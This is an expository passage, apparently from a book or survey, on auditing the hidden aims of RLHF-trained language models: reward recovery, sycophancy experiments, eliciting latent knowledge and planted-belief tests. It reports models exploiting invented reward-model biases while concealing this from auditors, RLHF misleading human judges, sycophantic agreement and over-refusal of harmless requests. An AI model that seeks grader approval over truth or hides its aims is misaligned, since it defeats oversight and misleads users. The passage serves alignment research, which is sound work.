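Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keep track of many possible rewards instead of choosing one. Their reward is again a weighted sum of text features. They start with a bell curve centred on zero for each weight, and assume that the probability of preferring the later output is

σ(α θ · d),

where α is a fixed number that sets how reliable the preferences are. They update the weights with Bayes' rule, using an approximation that treats each weight as independent. They do this in five rounds, each with new pairs, and the result of one round is the starting point for the next.

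The sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances measures the remaining ambiguity. For Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, this sum was −196 with one round and −897 with five. The reward ranked pairs correctly 76.0% of the time with one round and 75.2% with five.

The large change in the total is the sum of small changes in many weights. If there is one weight for each of the model's 2,048 internal features, the typical variance fell only from about 0.91 to 0.65. Bayes' rule gives the same answer whether an observer uses the evidence all at once or in batches, so dividing the same pairs into rounds cannot in itself reduce the ambiguity. Any real reduction must come from using more pairs. The distribution can also narrow around a wrong reward if the assumed form of the reward is wrong.

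Bou and colleagues also tested whether the remaining uncertainty about the reward could help detect spurious features. They added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and tried to identify the outputs those prompts produced. They report each signal's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random output from a prompt with keywords above a random output from a prompt without them, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.55 to 0.58 for the toxicity of the outputs, 0.63 to 0.71 for the average recovered reward, and 0.86 to 0.88 for the uncertainty about the reward. This uncertainty also had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data.

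That correlation follows largely from the method. If φⱼ is a text's value on feature j and σⱼ² is the variance of the matching weight, the variance of the text's reward is

Σⱼ σⱼ² φⱼ².

The researchers rescaled the features to average zero, so this sum grows as a text moves away from the average. An auditor can therefore use the probe to flag unusual texts, but not to show that RLHF taught the model to exploit a keyword, because the researchers added the keywords during the audit.

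The retraining test is better evidence. When the researchers retrained the original model with the reward from the first round, it avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from rounds two to five, its toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward, and its answers were fluent. An auditor who checked only accuracy on pairs might have missed the problem with the first reward, since accuracy was almost the same after one round as after five. Retraining produces new kinds of output, and a reward that ranks the old ones correctly may score the new ones inaccurately.

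The method also worked on Llama-3.1-8B, where it ranked 77.3% of the toxicity pairs correctly. When the true reward was a model of helpfulness instead, it ranked 72.9% of pairs correctly.

### Larger models and more flexible rewards

Beigi and colleagues tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters. These models are still small and far behind the best current ones. They fitted a neural network with 98 million parameters, which can represent more complicated rewards than a weighted sum can. For each prompt, they trained the network to score one answer from the RLHF model above four from the original model.

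Researchers tried to recover five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and true scores, where 1 means an identical ranking, ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. GPT-4 preferred the answers of a model retrained on the recovered reward to those of the original RLHF model 46% to 49% of the time, which is close to an even split.

Under one assumption about how RLHF changes behaviour, a reward is provably determined except for a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. An auditor could therefore learn how much training favoured agreeing with a user over correcting them on one question, but not whether it favoured answering medical questions over answering legal ones. The proof does not remove the ambiguity between goals and mistakes, because it assumes a particular planner, meaning a particular way of turning reward into behaviour.

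Beigi and colleagues looked for unwanted incentives by breaking the recovered reward into simpler features and finding those with unusually high scores on examples of bad behaviour. In a model that wrote needlessly long answers, these features included restatement, padding and unnecessary caveats. Penalizing such features in an overcautious model cut its refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. But the method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the bad behaviour, so the auditor must already know roughly what to look for.

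*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* uses a language model to propose the objectives, so people don't have to specify them in advance. The method combines them into a weighted sum that captures more than 90% of the behaviour of several public reward models. In a safety test, the method revealed that training had also made a model more willing to discuss illegal acts. However, it uses the true reward's scores, which an outside auditor wouldn't have.

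### Objectives that depend on the user

These experiments show that researchers can recover a usable reward when they know roughly what training rewarded and choose prompts that elicit it. Most of the experiments used toxicity, which is usually visible in the text itself, and prompts likely to produce toxic replies. An auditor who didn't know the objective would not know which prompts to choose. For example, questions on which users are right would not show whether a model was optimizing for approval or truth, because both objectives would favor the same answer.

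Another obstacle is that the methods of Joselowitz, Patel and Bou and their colleagues fit a reward that depends only on the output. The sentence "the evidence for antibiotics is unclear" would get the same score whether the doctor believed it or not. Suppose RLHF taught the chatbot to give every doctor the verdict they already held, and the doctors were evenly split between the two verdicts. Neither verdict would become more common overall, so the fitted reward would favor neither and miss the objective.

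Beigi and colleagues' reward also depends on the prompt, so it could in principle represent agreement with a doctor. They did not test this. Their examples of bad behaviour were exploiting a flawed reward model, writing at excessive length and refusing harmless requests.

*Diff Mining* (2026) comes closer to testing a hidden objective, though it looks for words instead of fitting a reward. It compares how likely a model is to write each possible next word before and after further training. The researchers applied it to a model that others had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. Some of the words that stood out matched the planted beliefs, including ones about chemical elements and the programming language Perl. The researchers could check the words against a list of the planted beliefs, but an auditor without the list would have to work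 out what the words had in common and whether the model's beliefs about reward models affected its behavior.

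## Errors that follow common text and errors that follow human opinion

Comparing a chatbot's answers before and after RLHF reveals nothing about habits that RLHF left unchanged. Many of these come from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, mostly from the internet. The model may therefore give an answer because it is common in text, whether or not it is correct or what the user wants to hear. When the answer is wrong, the error can resemble approval-seeking, because human mistakes are also common in text.

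### Errors that next-word prediction explains

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used this history to predict errors before testing for them. (Autoregression means next-word prediction.) They reasoned as biologists do when they expect birds that bury seeds to have good spatial memory. They predicted that language models would do worse on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones, and worse when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text, even if a fixed rule determines the answer.

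The second prediction follows from Bayes' rule. A model looks for the most probable output given the input, and

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

For a cipher, only one output fits the input, so the last term should not matter. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives some weight to several outputs, and then the more common text has an advantage. One test sentence was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", and GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl". Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's decoding favours "owl" over "own" by 9 to 1, while "own" is 1,000 times as likely to end such a sentence. Combining the two gives odds of about 111 to 1 in favour of "own".

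The cipher was rot-13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. People use it in online forums to hide spoilers. The table shows the accuracy of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on this and four other tasks.

| Task | Correct answer is likely text | Correct answer is unlikely text |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a rot-13 message | 51% | 13% |
| Put a reversed list of words back in order | 97% | 53% |
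| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Form an acronym from first letters | 76% | 67% |

In the cipher test, the coded messages were about equally improbable in every condition, so unusual input can't explain the drop in accuracy. In the article-swapping test, both the input and the output became less likely, and McCoy and colleagues needed further experiments to conclude that the output was probably responsible.

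Rare tasks were also harder, as predicted. GPT-4 could multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but made mistakes when multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

In the most informative test, the researchers predicted which wrong answer the models would give. They changed one word in each of a set of ordinary sentences to a similar but implausible word, encoded the sentences in rot-13 and asked the models to decode them. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 restored the ordinary sentence more often than they gave the correct decoding. Careless decoding would also produce wrong letters, but they would seldom form a more sensible sentence. As with the pupil who wrote 78 for 306 − 138, the particular wrong answer is much stronger evidence than the fact that the answer was wrong.

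Training models to reason reduced these effects but did not remove them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It did about as well on rare tasks as on common ones, except when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", the model was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It also wrote longer reasoning when the answer was unlikely. When it formed acronyms from second letters instead of first letters, it reasoned for much longer, although its accuracy was 99.9%. The length of its reasoning showed a difference that its answers did not, as response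 times did in the balance scale studies.

### Familiar questions with altered answers

Newer models make a related mistake when a question closely resembles a famous one. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 people who took the test did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5% correctly, compared with 50.5% of the originals.

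Of the models' errors on the altered riddles, 90.8% came from looking for a trick that was not there. To test memorization, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more often it solved that riddle and the less often it solved the altered version. Neither poor reasoning in general nor a tendency to please the user would predict this combination.

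The models answered without extended reasoning, which helped o1-preview and might have helped them too. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided the mistake on most of the altered riddles, so the tendency isn't universal.

Mathematical problems can trigger the same mistake. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), several models gave the classic answer to the Monty Hall problem, that a game show contestant should switch doors, even though the problem had been altered to make switching the wrong choice. *ReverseMath* (2026) describes models that return a problem's original answer after researchers have reversed the problem to ask for something else. In one case the original answer was 20 and the new one was −1. The model calculated −1, wrote that a number of feet can't be negative, and then gave 20 as the value of 100 − |−1|. This tendency was weaker on newer test problems, which models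 are less likely to have seen in training.

An error that follows common text does not prove that a model optimizes for common text. Almost every riddle-like question on the internet contains a trick, so a system that aims at truth but reads carelessly might also expect one. Fascendini and colleagues reply to this objection that, whatever we call the process, the models did not check whether a trick was needed. The altered mathematics problem is harder to explain as a reasonable guess, because the model had already found the correct answer.

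### Imitated falsehoods

People's misconceptions are common in text, so text prediction can also produce errors that match human opinion. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely given the model's training text, and contrasts such answers with errors from ordinary inability. GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1,241 and 123 (the correct product is 152,643), and nothing in its training rewarded that answer. It also said that cracking your knuckles a lot may cause arthritis, a claim many people have written.

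A larger model predicts text better, so it should make fewer arithmetic errors but repeat more misconceptions. Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, and found that larger models were generally less truthful. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 gave a true but unhelpful answer, and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant.

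Part of this pattern could come from the test's design. The test's designers discarded some questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which would lower that model's score relative to smaller ones. But a different family of models showed the same trend, and larger models did better on similarly worded questions that did not involve misconceptions.

GPT-3 had not gone through RLHF, so its agreement with popular misconceptions can't have come from training on human approval. However, an observer who saw only its answers might have suspected that it was telling people what they already believed.

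TruthfulQA is now a weaker test than it was in 2021. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) shows that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that pairs one correct answer with one incorrect answer. Their post, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, reports that models scored similarly on both versions, which suggests the models had not been exploiting the flaw much. It also reports that larger models no longer do worse, even before RLHF.

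Some answers in the paired version can still be guessed from their style. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that uses only six features of an answer's style, such as its length and number of negations. It picked out true answers 68.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The main reason, according to the paper's online summary, is that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This pattern is natural, since the right answer to a question about a misconception is often "no", but a model could use it to score well without knowing the facts. Namjoo and colleagues released 476 of the 790 pairs as a subset on which their classifier does barely better than chance.

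### The direct translator and the human simulator

Errors that follow a human judge need a different explanation from errors that follow text. In the thought experiment about a diamond in a vault, Christiano and colleagues describe two ways a system could answer a judge's questions and how each would work. The AI system guarding the vault has its own detailed model of the world, which might record what is at every point in space. A person's model is coarser, with possibilities such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

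The direct translator finds where the system's model places the diamond, checks whether it is inside the vault, and answers accordingly. The human simulator uses only the video and the list of actions, predicts what a person would conclude from them, and gives that conclusion as its answer.

The translator corresponds to a truth target and makes the system's own mistakes, while the simulator corresponds to an approval target and makes the judge's mistakes. But copying human conclusions is also a way to fit data that humans have labelled, so making the judge's mistakes would not show that the system had approval as a goal.

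Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the thought experiment into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their example is an AI weather reporter that sees measurements of temperature, rain and wind. Its developers train it by marking its answers, but they can't mark answers about facts they can't observe, such as whether the sun was shining.

A variation on their example shows the basic difficulty. Suppose the wind gauge works throughout training, and the developers mark answers about wind against its readings. An honest reporter reports its own belief about the wind, and a simulator reports what the developers would conclude from the gauge. Both give the same answers, so they earn the same marks. If the gauge later jams at zero while other measurements point to a storm, the honest reporter describes a storm and the simulator describes a calm day.

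Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training method that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not imply that dishonest agents are likely, and training may favour honest ones for reasons it does not cover, such as simplicity.

Looking inside a model can help when its behaviour doesn't explain its errors. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. It then trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise correct answers in prompts without Bob. The probes also worked well on prompts with Bob, especially in the middle layers, so the models still represented the right answer while giving the wrong one. An observer with such a probe could distinguish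 a model that copies Bob's mistakes from one that shares them, though errors that researchers plant deliberately may be easier to detect than errors that arise on their own.

Another approach tries to change which answers training favours. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model with evaluators of varying thoroughness and tells it how thorough each one is. After training, it asks the model for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The hope is that the model has learned how answers change as evaluation improves, and can extend that pattern to evaluators better than any used in training.

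### Approval without correctness

Human judges make predictable errors, and a model can earn higher ratings by learning to predict them. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue, discusses AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that the best explanation of human ratings includes the raters' errors. One participant describes a selection effect in which training removes the bad answers that raters notice and penalize, and reinforces the ones they miss and reward.

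Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in an ordinary RLHF process. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts and its solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing the judges but not at giving correct answers. The judges' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as right, rose by 24.1% on the reading task and 18.3% on the programming task.

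A rise in the false positive rate alone would not show that a model had become more misleading. For example, a model might give 100 wrong answers, of which judges miss 20. If RLHF then removes 60 of the errors that judges catch, 40 wrong answers remain and judges still miss 20. The false positive rate has risen from 20% to 50%, although the model is more accurate and no more persuasive. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the stronger evidence is that approval rose while correctness did not.

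That result is now in doubt. A later review of the released code, posted on LessWrong, reported bugs that made the training set-up unrealistic, and found no support for the claim after correcting one of the experiments. The argument about selection does not depend on this experiment, but it gives no estimate of the effect's size.

### Copying a weaker supervisor's mistakes

If a model is much more capable than its supervisor, it might copy the supervisor's errors or it might use what it already knows to correct them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with a small model in the role of the supervisor. They trained a large model on labels that the small one had produced, mistakes included, and measured how much of the gap between the two it closed:

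performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Here "student" is the accuracy of the large model after training on the supervisor's labels, and "ceiling" is its accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student accuracy is 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the large model has recovered half of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. If it copied the supervisor perfectly, it would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

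Student models usually did better than the models that supervised them. GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, with an added incentive to favor its own confident answers, typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Larger students also agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students.

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that a model trained on flawed judgments can still learn to aim for the truth, but it may not carry over to human supervisors. Burns and colleagues point out that future models may be very good at predicting what people think, since people wrote so much of the training text. A small model's mistakes may be harder to predict, and so harder to copy. A student model that corrects a small model's errors could therefore still learn to reproduce the errors of a human supervisor, such as a doctor.

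*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found that a student model gains more when it and its supervisor model know different things. It also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so a capable supervisor may make the same mistakes as its student.

### Measuring agreement in errors

Two test-takers can make the same mistakes by chance, especially if both make many. To correct for this, researchers subtract the agreement they would expect by chance. If c_obs is the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance, then

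κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, and 1 means complete agreement. If the two have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated,

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

In an invented example, a chatbot answers 80 of 100 medical questions correctly and a reviewer answers 70 of them correctly. If their errors were unrelated, the expected share of questions that both get right or both get wrong would be c_exp = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. If both are wrong on 15 questions, both are right on 65, so the observed share, c_obs, is 0.80 and κ is 0.18/0.38, or about 0.47.

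This measures whether they fail on the same questions, but not whether they give the same wrong answers. An observer can apply the formula again to the 15 questions that both got wrong. If each question has three wrong options and people choose among them evenly, two wrong answers match by chance a third of the time. If 12 of the 15 match, κ is (0.80 − 0.33)/0.67, or about 0.70. But wrong options are seldom equally tempting. If 70% of all wrong answers go to one popular option and 15% to each of the others, the probability that two unrelated wrong answers match is 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.535, and κ falls to about 0.57.

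Even a high κ can't show that the chatbot is seeking the reviewer's approval, because it could have learned the same misconceptions from the same texts, as GPT-3 did. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes converge, though models that take a test separately have no reason to please one another. Agreement in errors is therefore useful mainly for finding questions where a further experiment might be informative.

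### Changing only the user's opinion

Researchers can test whether a person's opinion causes an error by changing only the opinion in the prompt. A misconception learned from the training data would produce the same error in both versions. *SWAY* (2026) defines sycophancy by what the same model would have answered if the user had taken a different position. Its score compares how often a model gives an answer when the prompt leans towards that answer and when it leans away.

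The simplest effect size is a difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(wrong answer | user states it) − P(same wrong answer | user states no opinion).

Suppose a chatbot repeats a user's mistake 70% of the time. If it makes the same mistake 10% of the time when the user gives no opinion, the opinion raises the error rate by 60 percentage points. If it makes the mistake 65% of the time without the opinion, the opinion adds only 5 points, and most of the agreement comes from something else.

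In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's incorrect opinion 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across models. These rates include any errors the models would have made without hearing the opinion. The 4-point and 20-point falls in accuracy that Christophe and colleagues measured in DeepSeek V3.1 are effects of the user's suggestion, because they compare the same questions with and without it.

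Even if users' opinions affect a system's answers, that doesn't establish that the system optimizes for approval, because an opinion can also be evidence. Suppose a system is 70% sure of its answer to a question with two options, which gives odds of about 2.3 to 1 in favour of that answer. If users are right 60% of the time, their disagreement favours the other answer by 1.5 to 1, so a system that aims at truth should keep its answer. If users are right 90% of the time, their disagreement favours the other answer by 9 to 1, and the system should switch. A system that aims at truth should therefore respond much more to reliable users than to unreliable ones.

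The evidence is mixed on whether models give more weight to the opinions of more expert users. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, describing users as beginner, intermediate or advanced changed the rate of sycophancy by at most 4.4% for any model, which is hard to reconcile with careful weighing of testimony. But in another study, DeepSeek V3.1 shifted much further when a user claimed to be a medical expert. The studies used different models and descriptions of expertise, and claiming to be an expert may matter more than claiming to be advanced.

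A model might also repeat an answer because it appears in the prompt. *Pigeonholing* (2026) describes a test that uses geometry problems the model always solves. Researchers pick a random whole number between 0 and 100 as a wrong answer, which is very unlikely to be a popular misconception, and present it either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply. If the model repeats the number equally often in both conditions, a tendency to repeat whatever is already in the conversation would explain the error better than a tendency to please the user. If it repeats the number much more often when the user suggests it, then the error depends on who gave the answer.

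Evidence from inside language models suggests that a user's opinion can act before the model has settled on an answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the opinion reaches the part of the model that will produce the answer several layers (successive processing steps) before the model retrieves an answer, and that it biases the retrieval. This resembles a leading question colouring a person's memory more than a system finding the truth and then hiding it to win approval. The mechanism also varied with how the user expressed the opinion, so a single account may not cover every kind of sycophancy.

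None of these experiments varies what the model believes about how its grader will judge the answer. A chatbot might agree with users because it expects to be rated, or because conversations in its training text usually contain polite agreement. Either cause would produce a large effect of opinion.

### Truth against kindness

Experiments on sycophancy also provide little evidence about whether a model has a truth target or an outcome target, because a system with either would normally correct a user's mistake. A case like the frightened patient's can distinguish these targets. The table extends that case to patients who would accept the operation even if they heard the true risk, and to overseers who either penalize false statements or reward whatever comforts the patient.

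| Would the truth make the patient refuse a needed operation? | What the overseer rewards | Approval target | Truth target | Outcome target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Accuracy | True figure | True figure | Comforting figure |
| Yes | Comfort | Comforting figure | True figure | Comforting figure |
| No | Accuracy | True figure | True figure | True figure |
| No | Comfort | Comforting figure | True figure | True figure |

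Existing experiments on related conflicts do not fill in this table. In the cake scenarios that Murthy and colleagues used, a kind answer pleases the listener, so kindness and approval favor the same answer. *AI-LieDar* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) placed models in simulated conversations where the truth conflicted with a goal, and found that every model was truthful less than half of the time. But the researchers assigned the goals in the prompt, so the result mostly measures how models trade honesty against instructions. Neither study shows whether a model would choose a helpful falsehood on its own. A suitable test would leave the goal out of the prompt and independently vary the harm that the truth would do and what the overseer rewards.

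## Changing what a model believes about its grader

Experiments on sycophancy vary the user's opinion, but developers can also change what a model believes about its grader. In synthetic document finetuning (SDF), they generate thousands of documents that take some claim for granted and train the model on them until it behaves as if the claim were true.

Suppose a developer uses SDF to convince the antibiotic chatbot that its grader prefers answers that mention zinc. A chatbot with a truth target has no obvious reason to mention zinc when a doctor asks about urinary tract infections. If it would mention zinc in 1% of its answers, and a chatbot with an approval target would in 50%, a single mention multiplies the odds that the target is approval rather than truth by 50.

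Changing what a model believes can also help tell an aim from a habit. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. Similarly, a chatbot that flatters people out of habit would keep flattering them after learning that its grader penalises flattery.

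### A model that exploits invented biases

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a model with a known aim of this kind. The researchers listed 52 fictional biases, or errors that reward models might make when scoring answers. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even omelette recipes. They used generated documents to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, that all 52 biases were real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

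The model went on to exploit biases that it had never been trained to exploit. The researchers had held out five of the 52 for this test, and they introduced new ones at test time. The only thing connecting the 52 behaviours was the model's belief that reward models liked them, so the best explanation for the untrained ones is that the model was aiming for a high score. The experiment can't show whether ordinary training produces the same aim, because this training taught it directly through the other 47 biases.

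At first the model readily admitted that it wanted high scores, so the researchers trained it not to admit this, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions. They then gave it to four teams of auditors who did not know its history. After the teams had investigated freely, the researchers told each one about one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason.

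Auditors who chatted with the model found many oddities, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe, which the model said added depth of flavour. When asked to rate its own sycophancy, the model answered 8.5 out of 10. Some auditors wrote the start of its answer as private notes about what not to mention, and the model sometimes continued by saying that it should avoid mentioning reward models.

Three teams found the right explanation and the 52 biases. Each team's breakthrough came when it found the few training documents that described the biases. The fourth team had no access to the training data and failed. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and notes that real audits may not have a small set of documents that explains everything.

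The fastest team needed one researcher for 90 minutes. The researcher used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. They gave the model a phrase about an AI with concerning behaviours and found that one of the features it activated also responded to text about reward-model biases. An ordinary search of the training data for text with a similar meaning to the phrase found the same documents, so the team's success did not require looking inside the model.

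The tool did better than the search when the auditor started from an odd answer. Searching the data for a chocolate omelette recipe returned only other recipes. But when the model wrote its own omelette recipe, features about reward-model biases were active alongside features about cooking. Researchers switched these features on and off and found that they caused the model to add chocolate, which confirmed what its errors had suggested.

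### Why planting one belief was not enough

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research wanted to measure reward-seeking in models whose aims are unknown. They define the strength of reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

The simplest way to change those beliefs is to describe the grader in the prompt, and this sometimes works. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give the example of a model whose user wanted a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But a model may disbelieve a strange claim in its prompt, and models sometimes recognise such tests and answer accordingly. The researchers therefore used SDF, which works in four steps:

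1. The researchers write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true.
2. A language model breaks the description into separate facts.
3. The same language model expands the facts into about 4,600 documents, such as blog posts, memos, news articles and academic papers.
4. The researchers train the model under study to predict the text of these documents, much as in pretraining.

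The claims concerned three choices in programming style that have no right answer. One was whether to build a list in Python with a one-line expression called a list comprehension or with a longer for-loop. The others were whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to handle errors or let the program stop when something goes wrong. One invented document, the script of a screencast, said that graders treat list comprehensions as a sign of expertise. The documents described only what people or graders wanted, never what AI models did, because a model could otherwise have imitated the models it read about.

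In preliminary tests, the researchers used documents to plant one belief at a time in models they had trained to please a particular party, such as OpenAI's leadership. A model should have responded most to documents about the party it was trying to please, but its behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. The models' written reasoning explained why. For example, one model trying to please OpenAI's leadership had read that a fictional EU law favoured list comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with EU law, so it wrote list comprehensions.

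The researchers call this belief transfer, and it is also a flaw in the zinc example. Developers usually want graders to reward what helps users, so a chatbot that learned its grader rewarded mentions of zinc might reasonably infer that zinc was good for patients. A chatbot with a truth or outcome target might then mention zinc too, which would make the Bayes factor much smaller than 50. Anthropic's experiment had less of this problem because its documents described the biases as errors.

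### Opposite beliefs in two copies

Højmark and colleagues solved the problem by training one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers list comprehensions and users prefer for-loops, and another copy on documents in which these preferences are reversed. A model that optimizes for pleasing users can no longer infer their preferences from the grader's, because the two conflict in the documents.

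The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used list comprehensions. The table shows invented results for three kinds of model:

| The model's aim | Copy 1: grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | Copy 2: grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasing the grader | 80% | 30% |
| Pleasing users | 30% | 80% |
| Neither, but it likes comprehensions | 80% | 80% |

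The simplest measure is the first percentage minus the second. It is 50 points for the model that pleases the grader, −50 for the one that pleases users and 0 for the third. Subtracting also removes the effect of reading a lot about list comprehensions, which could make both copies use them more often.

For most of their results, the researchers used a difference in log-odds instead. Write R for the rate of a feature f in one copy's programs. The log-odds gap is

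Δ = ln[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂ / (1 − R₂)],

where R₁ is the rate when the grader prefers f and the other party prefers the alternative, and R₂ is the rate when the preferences are reversed. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, they add 1 to the number of programs that have the feature and 2 to the total.

Suppose each copy writes 298 usable programs, and that 239 of the first copy's programs and 89 of the second's contain list comprehensions. Then R₁ = 240/300 = 0.8 and R₂ = 90/300 = 0.3, so

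Δ = ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ 1.39 + 0.85 = 2.23.

Since e^2.23 is about 9.3, the odds of a list comprehension are about nine times as high when the grader prefers one. A negative Δ would mean the model followed users' preferences instead.

Log-odds make it easier to compare features that are already very common or very rare. A rate of 98% can't rise by ten points, but an increase from 98% to about 98.7% multiplies the odds by 1.5, as does an increase from 50% to 60%.

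The grader's opponent was the model's users, OpenAI's leadership (representing its developer), or EU law. The researchers included EU law as a control because they expected it to matter least to a model writing code. A positive gap shows only that the grader had more influence than that particular opponent. Because the style choices have no correct answer, the tests help show whose approval the model seeks but provide little evidence about whether it has a truth target.

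### Testing the method on models with known aims

To test whether the gap identifies what a model is aiming at, the researchers made three model organisms from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each organism, they instructed the original model to act for that party in tasks where the parties disagreed, and kept the attempts in which it did so. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing the party appeared to be its own goal, and trained on the results.

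On short Python tasks, the gaps identified the right party for all three organisms. For example, the organism trained to please the grader used list comprehensions 81 points more often when the grader preferred them and users didn't than when the preferences were reversed. The grader and leadership organisms also gave the expected results on three sets of more complicated tasks.

The organism trained to please users instead had an average gap that slightly favoured the grader on those three sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to the organism rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and its habit of ranking OpenAI's policies above users' requests often hindered earlier attempts to make it please users. When the researchers asked the finished organism directly whom it optimized for, it named users 82% of the time, whereas the other two named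 their own party 94% and 99% of the time. Compared with the original model's, the organism's gap did move towards users on all four sets of tasks.

These explanations are plausible, but another check gave no sign that the organism trained to side with users was weaker than the others. In new conflicts between the parties, before any SDF, it took its party's side 72% of the time, compared with 67% for the grader's organism and 70% for the leadership's. With 54 attempts each, these rates are too close to rank the organisms. An auditor who didn't know how the users' organism was trained would have concluded from three of the four gaps that it cared slightly more about graders than about users. The method therefore seems more reliable for detecting a change in a model than for identifying its main aim from a single measurement.

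### Four checkpoints of o3

The researchers next studied four checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. Checkpoints are copies of a model saved during training, in this case while o3 was learning to solve problems by reinforcement learning. These four had not had safety training, so their behaviour is not that of the o3 that OpenAI released.

There were six ways to pair the four parties, three style choices and two directions for the beliefs, so each checkpoint required 36 separately trained copies. The researchers tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these involved a moral conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

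Averaged over all 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favour tended to rise during training, whichever party opposed the grader. The estimated probability that it was higher at the last checkpoint than at the first was 1.000 for each of the three opponents. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the gap between them changed much less. The rise in the grader's favour was clear on short Python tasks, but on a set that mixed coding with ethical dilemmas, the probability that the grader had gained on users was only 17%.

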